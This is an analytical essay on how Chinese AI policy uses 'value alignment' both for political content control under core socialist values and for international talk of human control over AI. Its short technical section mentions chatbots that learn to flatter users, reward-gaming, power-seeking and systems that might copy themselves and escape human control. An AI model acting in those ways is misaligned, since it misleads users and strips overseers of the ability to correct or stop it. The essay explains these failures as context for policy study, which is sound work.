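# Strategic ambiguity, sincere synthesis or bureaucratic layering: how to read China's two uses of "value alignment" for AI

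## What "value alignment" means in Chinese AI policy

Value alignment means making an AI system's goals and behaviour match chosen values. The phrase (in Chinese 价值对齐 or 价值观对齐) comes from computer science, where researchers first used it for the safety problem of stopping a capable machine from pursuing something its makers never wanted. Chinese officials draw on the vocabulary around it for two purposes. At home, regulators require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", a list that the Communist Party drew up, and the requirement covers what a chatbot may say about politics. To foreign audiences, Chinese diplomats and state media speak of keeping AI under human control and in line with the values of all humanity.

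### The technical meaning

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in 1960 that people had better be sure the purpose they build into a machine is the one they want. Because human purposes are hard to write down, engineers train a system on a measurable stand-in, and a capable system can learn to score well on the stand-in while missing the real aim. A chatbot rewarded when users like its answers, for example, may learn to flatter them. In *Unpacking the Ethical Value Alignment in Big Models*, a survey from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing, Yi and Xie (2023) link such stand-ins to reward-gaming, mistaken goals and power-seeking. The everyday harms they list are abuse, leaked personal data, confident falsehoods and help for swindlers. The extreme case is loss of control, when people can no longer direct, correct or stop the system.

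Developers start with a language model that has learned to predict text from a vast body of writing. They train it on sample questions paired with the answers they want until it imitates those answers. People then compare several of the model's answers to the same question and mark the better ones. Developers train a second program to predict these judgments, then adjust the model so that its answers score higher with that program. Engineers call this last stage reinforcement learning from human feedback.

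Nothing in the procedure settles which answers count as better. Yi and Xie write the degree of alignment as a formula, which in simplified notation is

f(M) = E[ Σᵢ P(vᵢ | y) ]

Here M is the model, y is an answer it gives, and P(vᵢ | y) is the probability that the answer satisfies a value vᵢ. The formula adds up those probabilities over a list of values and averages the total (the E) over many questions and answers. Yi and Xie define vᵢ as "some preset value" (某种预设的价值) and offer harmlessness, fairness and justice as examples. The formula would work the same way if the list included patriotism. They propose that a model is aligned enough when its answers satisfy the values about as well as answers written by people, so the result depends on which people write those answers.

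Tuning can favour some values even when nobody announces a choice. Yi and Xie gave ten models a questionnaire from moral psychology that covers care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The newer tuned models, including GPT-4, strongly favoured care and fairness but scored lower on the other three than LLaMA, a model without such tuning. Yi and Xie warn that the result may not be robust, because the questionnaire is short and the answers vary from run to run. Still, their explanation is plausible. Care and fairness correspond to the toxic language and bias that developers already worry about, while loyalty, authority and sanctity vary more between cultures. A government that wanted more weight on authority could ask for different training examples.

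The values can even be written as a paragraph of ordinary prose. *Adversarial Alignment* (2026), a paper on training models for politically sensitive subjects, includes the prompts its method uses. One tells a model to write answers that smear China. Another tells a model to act as an expert on China's national conditions, ideology and core socialist values, to correct answers that conflict with them, and to praise and expand on those that fit. The same method would teach different values if the second prompt were changed.

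Western research is not much clearer about its own alignment targets. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises the field for rarely trying to define values, even though researchers consider the stakes high. So a chatbot that refuses to discuss the Tiananmen crackdown because its developer trained it to may be well aligned in the technical sense, and people who object to its refusal are objecting to the values or to who chose them.

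### The twelve core socialist values

For public chatbots in mainland China, the Party chose them. It canonised the core socialist values (社会主义核心价值观) in 2012, when Hu Jintao, then general secretary, set them out in his report to the 18th Party Congress. There are twelve, in three groups:

- for the nation: prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony;
- for society: freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law;
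- for the citizen: patriotism, dedication to work, integrity and friendliness.

Most of these words could appear in any country's charter, so they give engineers little guidance, a difficulty that The Diplomat's *Aligning AI With China's Authoritarian Value System* stresses. The 2023 rules on generative AI accordingly pair the list with bans on particular kinds of content, including subversion, separatism, harm to the nation's image, obscenity, ethnic hatred and false information. Developers learn far more from these bans than from the twelve words. Party doctrine defines "democracy" and "freedom", as it does the "common values of all humanity", a separate list that the leadership uses internationally.

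Every developer builds some values into its models, but few governments write them into law. *Positive Alignment* (2026), which favours letting many communities adapt models to their own norms, calls China's strategy "unusually explicit" about its aim of steering acceptable values from the centre.

### The agencies

Five state bodies come up repeatedly in this subject. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI. The CAC issued the main binding rules on algorithms and generated content, and developers must register with it before they open a chatbot to the public.

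The National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes most of China's AI safety standards. It formally belongs to the national standards administration but works under the CAC's guidance. It also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding catalogue of risks and countermeasures first released in September 2024 and updated to version 2.0 in September 2025. According to the CAC's announcement of version 2.0, which Geopolitechs translated in *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, China's computer emergency response centre drafted it "under the guidance of" the CAC.

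The Ministry of Foreign Affairs conducts China's diplomacy, including on AI at the United Nations. In October 2023 it published the Global AI Governance Initiative, China's main statement on the subject to other governments.

The Ministry of Science and Technology, which runs research policy, led official work on AI ethics before chatbots became a political concern. An expert committee under it wrote the *Governance Principles for the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) and the *Ethical Norms for the New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), both advisory.

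The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology supervises the technology industries and issues the national plan for AI standards, which it published in 2020 and 2024. In 2026 the ministry and nine other departments issued a trial guideline on ethics review (Yao 2026, *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI*).

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, anquan (安全), for what English separates into safety, which is mostly about accidents, and security, which is mostly about enemies. National security is guojia anquan, cybersecurity is wangluo anquan, and AI safety is rengong zhineng anquan.

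Translators translate anquan as either "security" or "safety". The Diplomat translates the title of TC260's 2024 requirements for generative AI services as "Basic Security Requirements", while Georgetown University's translation of the national standard that followed, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), uses "Basic Safety Requirements" for the same Chinese words. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology avoided the choice by using both words in the English title of its *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025), a voluntary pledge for companies, although the Chinese title contains anquan only once.

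Because of this ambiguity, a Chinese "safety" test for a chatbot can include its answers about Taiwan without stretching the word. The ambiguity also lets officials group dangers that English speakers would treat separately. Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote on the CAC's website that version 2.0 of the framework guards national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival, according to *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily. An English reader who sees "AI safety" in a translated title cannot tell from the title alone which of these concerns the drafters had in mind.

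### The exact term and the wider vocabulary

Chinese researchers use 价值对齐 freely. Yi and Xie treat it as ordinary engineering language. Hu and Yan (2024), in *A Comparative Study of Value Alignment in Generative Artificial Intelligence*, use it beside an older expression, 价值导向, "value orientation". The two researchers, at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, had GPT-4 Turbo and Baidu's Ernie Bot write 720 commentaries on major international news stories. They concluded that the Chinese model better reflected the value orientation that China's mainstream promotes. Their abstract uses "alignment" for the process and "orientation" for the content it should deliver.

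Official documents lean heavily on the older wording:

| Document | Issuing body | Wording on values | Exact term? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Governance Principles*, 2019 | Science ministry's expert committee | AI should accord with human values and ethics (符合人类的价值观和伦理道德) | No |
| *Ethical Norms*, 2021 | Science ministry's expert committee | Build ethics into the whole AI life cycle | No |
| Rules on recommendation algorithms, in force 2022 | CAC and other departments | "Mainstream value orientation" (主流价值导向) | No |
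| Rules on deep synthesis (AI-generated media), in force 2023 | CAC and other departments | Correct political direction, public opinion orientation and value orientation | No |
| Interim measures on generative AI, 2023 | CAC and other departments | Uphold core socialist values | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, appendix, 2025 | TC260 | "Value alignment", in China Daily's English summary | Apparently yes |

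The exact term appears in only one of the six documents, which are a small sample of what Chinese ministries publish. The evidence for it there is a journalist's English paraphrase. Jiang writes that the appendix "mandates ultimate human control and value alignment", but he does not quote the Chinese sentence or report whose values it concerns.

Foreign analysts tend to blur the distinction. Nancy Yu, in *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots* (2024), calls the training that Chinese regulators demand "value alignment training", and The Diplomat uses "aligning" in its headline. The description is fair, since tuning is one of the main ways developers comply. But the 2023 measures use the verb "uphold" (坚持), which is the Party's ordinary word for loyalty to a principle and not a technical term.

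The double usage described here is in the wider vocabulary of values, ethics and control, which many documents show Chinese officials using in two senses. So far, there is very little evidence that they use the engineers' term itself in two senses.

### The double usage

In the domestic registration process Yu describes, alignment means control of political content. To pass the CAC's review, a Chinese developer must tune its chatbot to core socialist values and to Beijing's standard of political correctness. Developers also add keyword filters that cut off conversations about Party leaders, Taiwan or Tiananmen Square.

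Jiang's article in China Daily, an English-language paper with many foreign readers, uses the same phrase differently, to discuss machines that might acquire resources, copy themselves and compete with humanity for control. In it, Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, explains that the framework's new principle must guard against runaway risks to human survival. Jiang mentions national security and social stability, but not core socialist values.

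The CAC is behind both the registration rules and the framework, so the difference between the two uses of the term does not simply reflect a division between censors and diplomats. It does not follow the language of publication either. TC260 issued the framework with an official English version, but Sheehan and Singer judge that its main audience is Chinese agencies and developers, partly because it was released at a domestic cybersecurity event a week before the United Nations meetings where China presented a different AI initiative.

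No known official document explains whether a model that upholds core socialist values thereby respects human values, or whether these are separate requirements. Officials may be keeping this vague to suit two audiences. They may sincerely regard socialist values as China's version of values that all people share. Or the agencies may have written their texts for different purposes without anyone reconciling them.

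## Three readings of the double usage

The three possible explanations of the double usage are the two-audience, synthesis and layering readings. Existing theories support each one, though most come from studies of other subjects, such as companies, nineteenth-century diplomacy and China's energy ministries. In a review of research on ambiguity in organisations, Cappellaro (2023) distinguishes ambiguity that arises by itself, as the layering reading suggests, from ambiguity that people use on purpose, as the two-audience reading suggests. On the synthesis reading, officials do not think they are being ambiguous.

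### The two-audience reading

Eric Eisenberg (1984), a scholar of organisational communication, argued that vague language can work better than clear language. Members of an organisation have conflicting goals, and a vague statement lets them cooperate without first settling the conflict, an effect he called "unified diversity". Vagueness also makes change easier, because a leader can reinterpret an old statement without withdrawing it. And it protects people who already hold power, because listeners fill the gaps with whatever they already think of the speaker.

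*Strategic ambiguity in communicating public sector change* extends the theory to government, through a case study of New Zealand's main science-funding agency. Public bodies answer to more groups than companies do, and their communications staff can use ambiguity to manage competing demands without lying. In *Strategic Ambiguities*, a review of Eisenberg's collected essays, Evans reports that Eisenberg regards ambiguous communication as a force for personal and social transformation.

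A foreign government could read a sentence such as "AI should accord with human values" as a promise about safety, while a Chinese content regulator could read it as a familiar instruction, and both could endorse it.

Governments have done this before. In *The Authors Respond*, Stacie Goddard (2020) summarises her theory of why established powers accommodate some rising states and confront others. In her account, they judge a rising state by how it justifies its aims. But its leaders also have to satisfy people at home, so they need what Goddard calls multivocal rhetoric, appeals that different audiences hear differently. Bismarck, for example, defended Prussia's expansion by invoking both the treaties that kept the peace in Europe and the national rights that threatened those treaties. Established powers also take such reasons more seriously when they believe the international order they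 favour is under attack.

Goddard built the theory on American, Prussian, German and Japanese cases, and the political scientist David Kang doubts that models drawn mainly from Europe fit China. She replies that China has long experience of modern power politics and uses international forums skilfully. In 2020 she judged that China's language on some initiatives, including its overseas infrastructure programme, remained consistent with liberal norms. Her argument does not cover the vocabulary of AI values, but a foreign government worried about the lack of global AI rules is the sort of listener she describes.

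China also has its own principle for addressing foreigners, the "distinction between inside and outside" (内外有别), which holds that Chinese and foreign audiences are fundamentally different. *External Propaganda*, Lyhne-Gold's entry in a dictionary of Party language, traces it to the years after 1949. Propaganda officials ran separate publications for foreigners, such as the magazine China Reconstructs, founded in 1951, and the newspaper China Daily, launched in 1981. A 1990 circular from the Party's Central Committee called for closer attention to the characteristics of each country. The separation was easy to maintain while domestic broadcasts stayed at home and foreign-language magazines went abroad. By the 2000s some Chinese scholars argued that the internet had made it pointless and proposed "internal and external integration" (内外一体) instead. A commentary in the People's Daily, the Party's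 main newspaper, conceded that the internet had challenged the distinction but held that it would continue to guide foreign communications.

The principle of 内外有别 is weaker evidence for the two-audience reading than it first appears. Every embassy adapts its message to local habits, and this need not change what the message means. The principle also differs from the ambiguity that Eisenberg and Goddard describe, in which several audiences interpret one statement in their own ways, because it calls for separate messages. Separate messages are risky once outsiders can read the inside version, and anyone can now read the CAC's rules in English translation. Vague wording stays vague in translation, so if Chinese officials are addressing two audiences on purpose, they would do better to rely on it than to hope foreigners never see the domestic texts.

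Foreign audiences also differ. Krivokhizh and Soboleva (2025) write that Beijing faces the challenge of getting its message to different international audiences. A European regulator and an African diplomat may want different things from the same phrase.

Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) apply the strategic ambiguity reading to AI most directly in *Framing AI at the UN*, where they describe the ambiguity of China's UN speeches as deliberate. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media, comes close when he argues that Chinese institutions share the foreign vocabulary of AI safety while putting political security first at home. But his point is about priorities, and it would hold even if no official meant to confuse anyone.

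### The synthesis reading

Officials may instead use both "core socialist values" and "human values" sincerely, seeing no difference to hide. Mao Zedong supplied a basis for this view in *On Contradiction* (1937), where he argued that the universal exists within the particular. Applied to values, this means that people hold human values only in the form their own history has given them, and socialist values would be the Chinese form. Officials elsewhere reason similarly. An American diplomat who moves from the First Amendment to the universal right of free expression probably does not think she has changed the subject.

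The political scientist Amitav Acharya used the term localisation for the process by which a shared norm acquires local content. In a 2004 article on Southeast Asia, he argued that local leaders adapt foreign ideas rather than simply accepting or rejecting them. They often resist at first. Then some of them see a use for the idea, prune the parts that clash with local beliefs, and graft the rest onto something their own people already accept. If this succeeds, the local version can influence others.

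Chinese AI vocabulary could have developed through these steps. Chinese researchers borrowed "value alignment" from English-language computer science, and Hu and Yan's pairing of it with the older "value orientation" looks like grafting. No scholar appears to have applied Acharya's theory to this vocabulary, and doing so would not prove sincerity, since local leaders can adapt a foreign norm because they believe in the result or to strengthen their own authority.

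Chinese scholars also describe norms spreading from China to other countries. Yuan Zhengqing and Song Xiaoqin (2015) studied the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, the rules of mutual respect and non-interference that China, India and Burma put forward in 1954. They criticise Western research for concentrating on how Western states spread their norms. In their account, China first promoted the principles to neighbours that shared its historical experience, then used diplomatic ties, conferences and foreign aid to bring them into more international treaties and to states with different ideologies. They say China did this through exchange between equals, without imposing a standard of "civilisation". Because Yuan and Song wrote in Chinese for Chinese academics, their argument is harder to dismiss as a show for foreigners. But the state's social science fund supported the work, so it may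 reflect what the state likes to hear.

For AI, *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of AI governance in several jurisdictions, comes closest to the synthesis reading. It describes China's approach to AI ethics as a "unique synthesis" of traditional values, state priorities and global aims. It also notes that China's 2022 position paper on AI ethics invokes the "common interests of humanity", while the country's principles focus on social stability and national security. This describes what the documents contain, not whether officials believe that the parts belong together. Nobody seems to have defended the synthesis reading as an explanation of the double usage.

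One of Xi Jinping's themes fits poorly with the synthesis reading. In June 2021 he called for a distinct Chinese system of discourse and narrative, and he later added that it should explain Chinese practice with Chinese theory. The China Media Project interprets this as a wish to establish that Chinese practice is unique. If socialist values are the local form of what everyone believes, it is odd to put so much effort into setting them apart. A defender could answer that a local form is by definition distinctive, but "shared" values would then guarantee very little agreement about what a chatbot should say.

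### A slogan that fits both readings

On 19 August 2013, at a national conference on propaganda and ideology, Xi called for new concepts, categories and expressions that are 融通中外. The first two characters suggest blending and connecting, and the last two mean China and abroad. English translations differ in emphasis. China Media Project's *Telling China's Story Well* translates the phrase as "integrate the Chinese and the foreign", which sounds like a search for common meaning, while Lyhne-Gold's "understandable both domestically and internationally" sounds like a search for better wording.

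The synthesis reading treats the slogan as sincere. If Chinese and foreign values overlap, officials need terms that describe the overlap, and "common values of all humanity" would be a good one. The phrase would then give countries a shared way to talk about values, as the Five Principles did for diplomacy.

The setting supports the two-audience reading. Xi was instructing propaganda officials, and the same passage told them to improve external propaganda and tell China's story well. According to the China Media Project (2026), he also used much harsher language in the speech, which became public only weeks later. In a 2020 People's Daily article, Xu Shana, an official in Fujian province, says the core of China's story is the Communist Party and why it succeeds. She argues that the Chinese dream is also one of peace and cooperation that others can share in, but she also wants communicators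 to expose certain Western powers as "self-interested, hypocritical and cold-blooded". On this evidence, the content was fixed before anyone looked for expressions that foreigners would accept.

An official can believe in the overlap and still want it well packaged, so we cannot tell the two readings apart from the slogan alone. Officials' responses when foreigners object to a new expression would be more useful evidence. If they change only the words, they were looking for packaging, but if they reconsider what the expression commits China to, that gives some support to the synthesis reading.

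### The layering reading

Double usage can also arise without a plan or a theory behind it. The CAC regulates online content, so it carried its established phrases about "value orientation" into its AI rules. The science ministry's experts wrote about research ethics, where "human values" is a common term. Diplomats addressed other governments in the language of the United Nations. A foreign analyst who compares these texts sees two meanings, but each office may only have been using its usual wording.

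In *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen describe layering as one type of gradual change, in which people add new rules on top of or beside old ones that stay in force. They expect it where defenders of the old rules are strong enough to keep them but cannot stop others from adding more. Chinese ministries plausibly fit this description. The Foreign Ministry cannot remove core socialist values from the CAC's rules, and the CAC has little reason to rewrite a diplomatic initiative. Mahoney and Thelen's theory is about rules, so applying it to vocabulary extends it.

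China specialists use the idea of "fragmented authoritarianism" to explain why such inconsistencies last. Brødsgaard credits Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg, who studied Chinese energy policy, with coining the term in 1988. They argued that ministries and provinces share authority below the top leaders. Many of these bodies hold equal rank and cannot give one another orders, so they have to bargain. Policy is therefore made piecemeal, and a document that several bodies must approve tends to include something for each.

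Several scholars say similar things about AI, though none of them explains the double usage this way:

- In a 2023 study for the Carnegie Endowment, Matt Sheehan breaks China's rules on algorithms, deep synthesis and generative AI into their terms, concepts and requirements, and traces the parts to academics, bureaucrats and journalists. He finds that information control is a central goal of all three, though not the only one.
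- Chen and Xu, in *State, Society, and Market*, describe Chinese AI governance as an assemblage in which officials, companies and social groups tackle separate problems. They point out that regulators took tools designed for the internet, such as identity checks and content moderation, and reused them for AI.
- Chen and Xu also report that Roberts and colleagues apply fragmented authoritarianism to AI governance, and that the political scientist Jinghan Zeng places China's AI practices within a wider but incoherent strategy of governing by digital means.

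A test of the layering reading would need Sheehan's method of tracing each term to its source, but he applied it to domestic rules, not diplomatic texts. Haiqing Yu (2026) also takes a "layered perspective" in *China's Approach to AI*, but her layers are energy, computing power, chips and talent.

There is a good deal of evidence against the bureaucratic layering reading. Scholars based the fragmented authoritarianism model largely on economic ministries, which foreigners could study most easily, and the Party controls its ideological wording more tightly than it controls power stations. RAND describes how the Party uses tifa (提法), set formulations that it spreads through the propaganda system to direct the bureaucracy. "Core socialist values" is one of them. Given this care over wording, the Party seems unlikely to let phrases accumulate at random.

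The model may also be out of date. *The End of Fragmented Authoritarianism?* (2021), an essay from the Japan Forum on International Relations, uses Xi's programme of military-civil fusion to ask whether it still holds. Bartley (2025), in *China's AI Development Trajectory*, finds that Beijing has tightened its coordination of AI development since 2022. In July 2025 Xi criticised local governments for reckless investment in strategic industries. Bartley concludes that the system is a hybrid, in which decentralised habits survive where markets dominate and vertical control prevails in technologies that the Party considers vital. *Geopolitics* (2025) goes further and interprets the state's 2015 industrial plan and its 2017 AI plan as parts of one ideological project. But the central government issued both plans, so they are poor evidence of whether ministries disagree.

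However, the evidence on tifa does not quite rule out the layering reading. The centre fixed the phrases "core socialist values" and "common values of all humanity", but it may never have decided which belongs in a text about AI or how a drafter should combine them. Agencies could then copy approved phrases exactly and still produce an unplanned result.

### What each reading predicts

| Reading | It predicts that | It would be in trouble if |
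|---|---|---|
| Two-audience | (1) one agency changes its wording when it changes audience; (2) official translations for foreigners blur or drop the political wording of the Chinese original | a text for foreign governments openly counted core socialist values among the human values AI should follow |
| Synthesis | (1) texts for Party insiders link socialist values to human values, although no foreigner needs persuading; (2) officials explain the link in the same way at home and abroad | internal guidance treated "common values" as a phrase for winning over foreigners |
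| Layering | (1) wording follows the issuing agency, whichever audience it addresses; (2) joint documents contain phrases that each agency copied from its earlier texts and nobody reconciled | a central body had told the agencies which wording to use for which audience |

The most familiar contrast, between a CAC rule for Chinese companies and a Foreign Ministry initiative for other governments, does very little to distinguish the two-audience reading from the layering reading. Both predict it, because the two texts differ in both audience and author. Chinese official messaging has long used different bodies for different audiences. Recorded Future (2022), a security company drawing here on the work of the China scholar Anne-Marie Brady, describes a division that lasted for many years from the 1980s. The Party's Propaganda Department managed domestic messages, and a separate office, known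 abroad as the State Council Information Office, managed foreign ones. The division was not strict, since according to Lyhne-Gold the government first treated the internet as a foreign matter and gave the external office control of it.

### Mixed readings

The readings describe different people at different moments, so more than one can be true.

Ambiguity may have begun as layering and become useful later. Perhaps nobody planned the two meanings, but a diplomat then noticed that foreign delegates took "human values" as a reference to safety and saw no reason to correct them. Mahoney and Thelen call a related process conversion, in which a rule stays in place while people put it to a new purpose. If this happened with AI, the early texts should look haphazard, and the later ones should stay vague at exactly the points where a definition would cause trouble. A single early document would not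 show what officials intended afterwards, because the first texts could have been written without a strategy even if officials adopted one later.

People in one office may also be sincere while people in another are calculating. A safety researcher in Shanghai may mean by "human values" roughly what a researcher in London means, while the propaganda official who approves her English summary mainly wants it to make a good impression. Research on organisations makes this plausible. Jarzabkowski, Sillince and Shaw (2010) found that different groups within one organisation used the same ambiguity for their own interests. Proof of cynicism in the propaganda system would therefore not show that the engineers on a standards committee were cynical too. Eisenberg's unified diversity could also operate between Chinese ministries, with officials deliberately choosing a broad phrase so that every department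 would sign, without any foreign audience in mind.

In the sovereignty variant, each state decides what "human values" means. China defines them as core socialist values, other countries define them as they like, and nobody judges the result. Yi and Xie's alignment formula leaves the definition open in the same way. The Five Principles, which include non-interference, are a respectable precedent for the variant in Chinese diplomacy. Foreign Minister Wang Yi came close to this position at the UN in September 2024, when he warned against using one's own values as the sole criterion for judgment.

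Unlike the two-audience reading, this variant requires no concealment, since a diplomat could explain the position openly and many governments would welcome it. Unlike the synthesis reading, it doesn't require anyone to believe that different countries' values are fundamentally the same. It would be hard to defend if Beijing gave "human values" a definite content and held other countries to it.

The variant is weak on human control. When governments disagree about what a chatbot should say about democracy, the effects stay mostly within their borders. The effects of an AI system that its operators can no longer stop would not, so other countries have an interest in how each state defines control. A consistent defender would therefore have to argue that control needs a common standard, while each state can choose its own values. Chinese texts for foreign readers often mention control and values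 together without saying whether states may also set their own standard for control.

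## Party doctrine on socialist values and shared human values

The synthesis reading holds only if officials have some account of how core socialist values can be China's form of values that all people share. Xi Jinping did not give one in his main speeches on the two lists. Chinese academics have since written several conflicting accounts, mostly for Chinese readers.

### The two lists compared

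Xi announced the six common values of all humanity (全人类共同价值) in 2015. The table lists them beside the closest of the twelve core socialist values. The Chinese wording of the twelve comes from *Cultivating and Practising the Core Socialist Values* by Shi Zhongying, a scholar of education.

| Common value | Nearest core socialist value | Match |
|---|---|---|
| 和平 peace | 和谐 harmony | Weak: one character in common |
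| 发展 development | None | None |
| 公平 fairness | 公正 justice | Close |
| 正义 justice | 公正 justice | Close |
| 民主 democracy | 民主 democracy | Exact |
| 自由 freedom | 自由 freedom | Exact |

The domestic word 公正 combines the first characters of 公平 and 正义, and roughly covers the meaning of both. English readers see "justice" on each list and may take it for a third exact match. Translations of 公平 also vary. China Daily (2015) used "equity" in its text of Xi's speech, while China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2015) used "fairness" in its summary.

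The other eight core values have no counterpart among the shared human values, although equality is close to fairness. Patriotism would be hard to include in an international list because people who share it want different things. Chinese and Indian patriots, for example, disagree about where the border between their countries runs. Prosperity (富强, literally "rich and strong") has a similar problem. Xi has explained China's wish for strength by pointing to the humiliations that followed the Opium War of the 1840s, which is a reason for China, but not every country, to be strong.

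Even terms that match exactly may not mean the same thing. *The Common Values of All Humanity from the Perspective of Marxist Subjectivity* (Lu Weiming and Liu Yiwa, 2024) applies the six values at three levels. Among states, democracy and freedom are aims for global governance. Within a country, they concern how the state governs, and for individuals, they concern awareness of oneself as a free and democratic agent. A Chinese diplomat who praises democracy may therefore mean that poorer states should have more say in the world, which implies no domestic commitment.

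### Xi's speeches on each list

On 4 May 2014 Xi spoke about core socialist values to students and teachers at Peking University. In the official English text, *Young People Should Practice the Core Socialist Values* (2020), he calls core values a country's standard for judging right and wrong. He says the twelve values carry forward Chinese tradition and "draw on the best of world civilization", which gives the synthesis reading a little support. But he also says that core values differ between countries because their natural conditions and histories differ, adding that "there are no two leaves exactly alike on earth". He does not describe the twelve as a local version of values that everyone holds.

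An official site reissued this speech in English in 2025 as *Cultivate and Practice the Core Socialist Values*, so the Party has not kept it from foreigners. Anyone who holds the two-audience reading therefore has to explain the double usage without assuming that the domestic list is hidden.

Xi presented the common values to the UN General Assembly on 28 September 2015, in his speech *Working Together to Forge a New Partnership of Win-win Cooperation*. He described the six values as common to all mankind and as "the lofty goals of the United Nations", and said the world was far from achieving them. In that passage he linked them to the UN, not to socialism.

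Both speeches quote the same classical saying, which is easy to miss in English. At Peking University, Xi recited twenty classical sayings that he said displayed "distinctive national features", including "When the Great Way prevailed, a public spirit ruled all under Heaven". In New York he used it to introduce the common values, and China Daily printed it in English as "The greatest ideal is to create a world truly shared by all". A later official translation, China Daily's *A New Partnership of Mutual Benefit and a Community of Shared Future* (2021), restores the reference to the Great Way.

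The phrase "greatest common denominator" has moved in the same direction. Xi used it in 2014 for values that China's 56 ethnic groups could all accept. Lin Bohai (2022), in *On the Dialectical Relation between the Common Values of All Humanity and the Community of Shared Future*, repeats an official formula that applies it to the whole world, across ideologies and social systems. The wider use could reflect a belief that Chinese and human values differ only in scale, or a speechwriter may simply have reused a familiar phrase.

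*Promoting the Common Values of All Humanity* (Yang Liyin, 2024) traces the later restatements. Xi first called for "promoting" the six values in April 2021 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in southern China. He repeated the call in his report to the 20th Party Congress in October 2022, and the congress wrote it into the Party constitution. The clause concerns China's conduct in international affairs, but Party members now have to profess the common values too, so the phrase is not only for foreign audiences.

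### How Party theorists relate them

*The Joint Construction of Chinese Values and the Common Value of All Mankind* (2022), by Zhang Sanyuan, a professor at Wuhan Institute of Technology, gives the fullest account. By "Chinese values" he means the core socialist values. He reports that Chinese scholars tend to make one of two mistakes. Some equate Chinese values with the common values, even calling the common values another way of expressing Chinese ones. Others separate the two completely, as if Chinese values could not also be human values. He argues that Chinese values are the particular and the common values the universal, a relation Mao described in *On Contradiction*.

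He lists four differences:

- The Chinese nation, and ultimately the Party, holds Chinese values. The common values belong to a community of many nations.
- Chinese values grew out of tradition, revolution and reform, whereas the common values came from world history and its present crises.
- Chinese values cover every part of social life. The common values are a minimum on which different peoples can agree.
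- Chinese values serve national rejuvenation, and the common values serve problems that no country can solve alone.

The synthesis reading needs this doctrine, but the doctrine has two weak points. Zhang Sanyuan writes that all six common values are also basic content of Chinese values, yet peace and development are not among the twelve core socialist values. His claim works only if Chinese values include more than that official list. He begins with a wider definition, which includes China's views on development, security, human rights and world order, but then narrows it.

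The other weakness in Zhang Sanyuan's argument is the special place he gives China. If the common values are universal and national values are particular, Danish values should be as good an instance of the common values as Chinese ones. Zhang denies that the common values are an "international edition" of Chinese values. But he also calls Chinese values their core element, and says that China must lead in building agreement on them because Western "universal values" do not qualify.

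Other theorists reject the premise that humanity shares a value outlook. Zheng Dongfang and Duan Tingfang, in *Preliminary Questions in the Study of the Common Values of All Humanity*, base their argument on a difference of one character. The domestic list consists of 价值观, a value outlook, while the international list consists only of 价值, values. Peace can be valuable to everyone even if people disagree about how to achieve it or what to sacrifice for it. On this view, socialist values cannot be China's instance of a shared outlook and are at most one country's outlook on things that everyone needs.

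Jiang Chang (2024), in *On Humanity's Common Value Outlook and Its Realisation*, agrees that humanity has no common value outlook yet, but he wants the world to build one. He insists that there can be only one, which leaves little room for a socialist version. By contrast, *Common Values of Humanity*, an article in a Beihang University journal, treats the six common values as an orientation as well as values, and proposes that China's orientation can be transformed into humanity's.

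These authors write in Chinese journals, for colleagues and students. That partly supports the synthesis reading, which predicts that insiders would link the two kinds of value even with no foreigners to persuade. But the state's social science fund paid for Zhang Sanyuan's work under a project on communicating Chinese values across cultures, and he ends with advice on national image and soft power. His report that scholars still disagreed seven years after the UN speech also fits the layering reading, because the leadership had fixed both phrases and left professors to connect them.

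### "Common" and "universal"

The Party's rejection of "universal values" (普世价值) as a Western idea is a good reason to doubt the whole doctrine. If officials adopted "common values" mainly to answer a Western slogan, their use of the phrase is no evidence that they believe in shared values. Sun Xiaohan (2017), in *Common Values and the Great Rejuvenation of the Chinese Nation*, blames the promotion of universal values for much of the world's unrest. *Differences and Transcendence*, a 2024 comparison of the two concepts' philosophical bases, calls the common values a counterattack. Wang Yonggui (2023) goes furthest, in *The Discursive Characteristics and Narrative System of the Common Values of All Humanity*, describing discourse as the front line of international ideological struggle and outward-facing discourse as a strategic task for ideological security.

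Internal guidance that treated "common values" as a phrase for winning over foreigners would be evidence against the synthesis reading. Wang Yonggui's article comes close to this, but he is a professor rather than an official giving instructions, and he also maintains that different peoples really do share the six values.

After the UN speech, some Chinese admirers of universal values welcomed Xi's list as a concession. One suggested that China's leaders were saying "common" only until conditions were ripe for "universal". Wang Tingyou (2016) rejected this reading in *"Common Values" Are Not the West's So-Called "Universal Values"*, published in Red Flag Manuscripts, a Party theory magazine. So writing for insiders is not necessarily candid, since a theorist may be defending a political line against other Chinese.

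Party theorists reply that they distinguish "common" from "universal" values on principle. In *Reflections on the Question of Universal Values*, Lin Jian argues that Marxism rejects universal values only as eternal truths, because people create values under particular historical conditions. On this view, the freedom and democracy that the bourgeoisie declared universal are products of their time. *Do Not Confuse Common Values with "Universal Values"*, by Xiang Jiuyu (People's Daily, 2016), defends the idea of common values on the grounds that human beings think in similar ways and meet similar problems, so even civilisations with no contact have arrived at similar values. In this usage, "common" values are those that people have come to share, while "universal" values are a Western model presented as valid everywhere and for all time.

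The distinction is coherent, and non-Marxists can also think that values have a history. But Xiang's evidence is much like what a defender of universal values would offer. Lin Jian's complaint that certain classes pass off their own values as universal applies equally to anyone who expects China's orientation to become humanity's.

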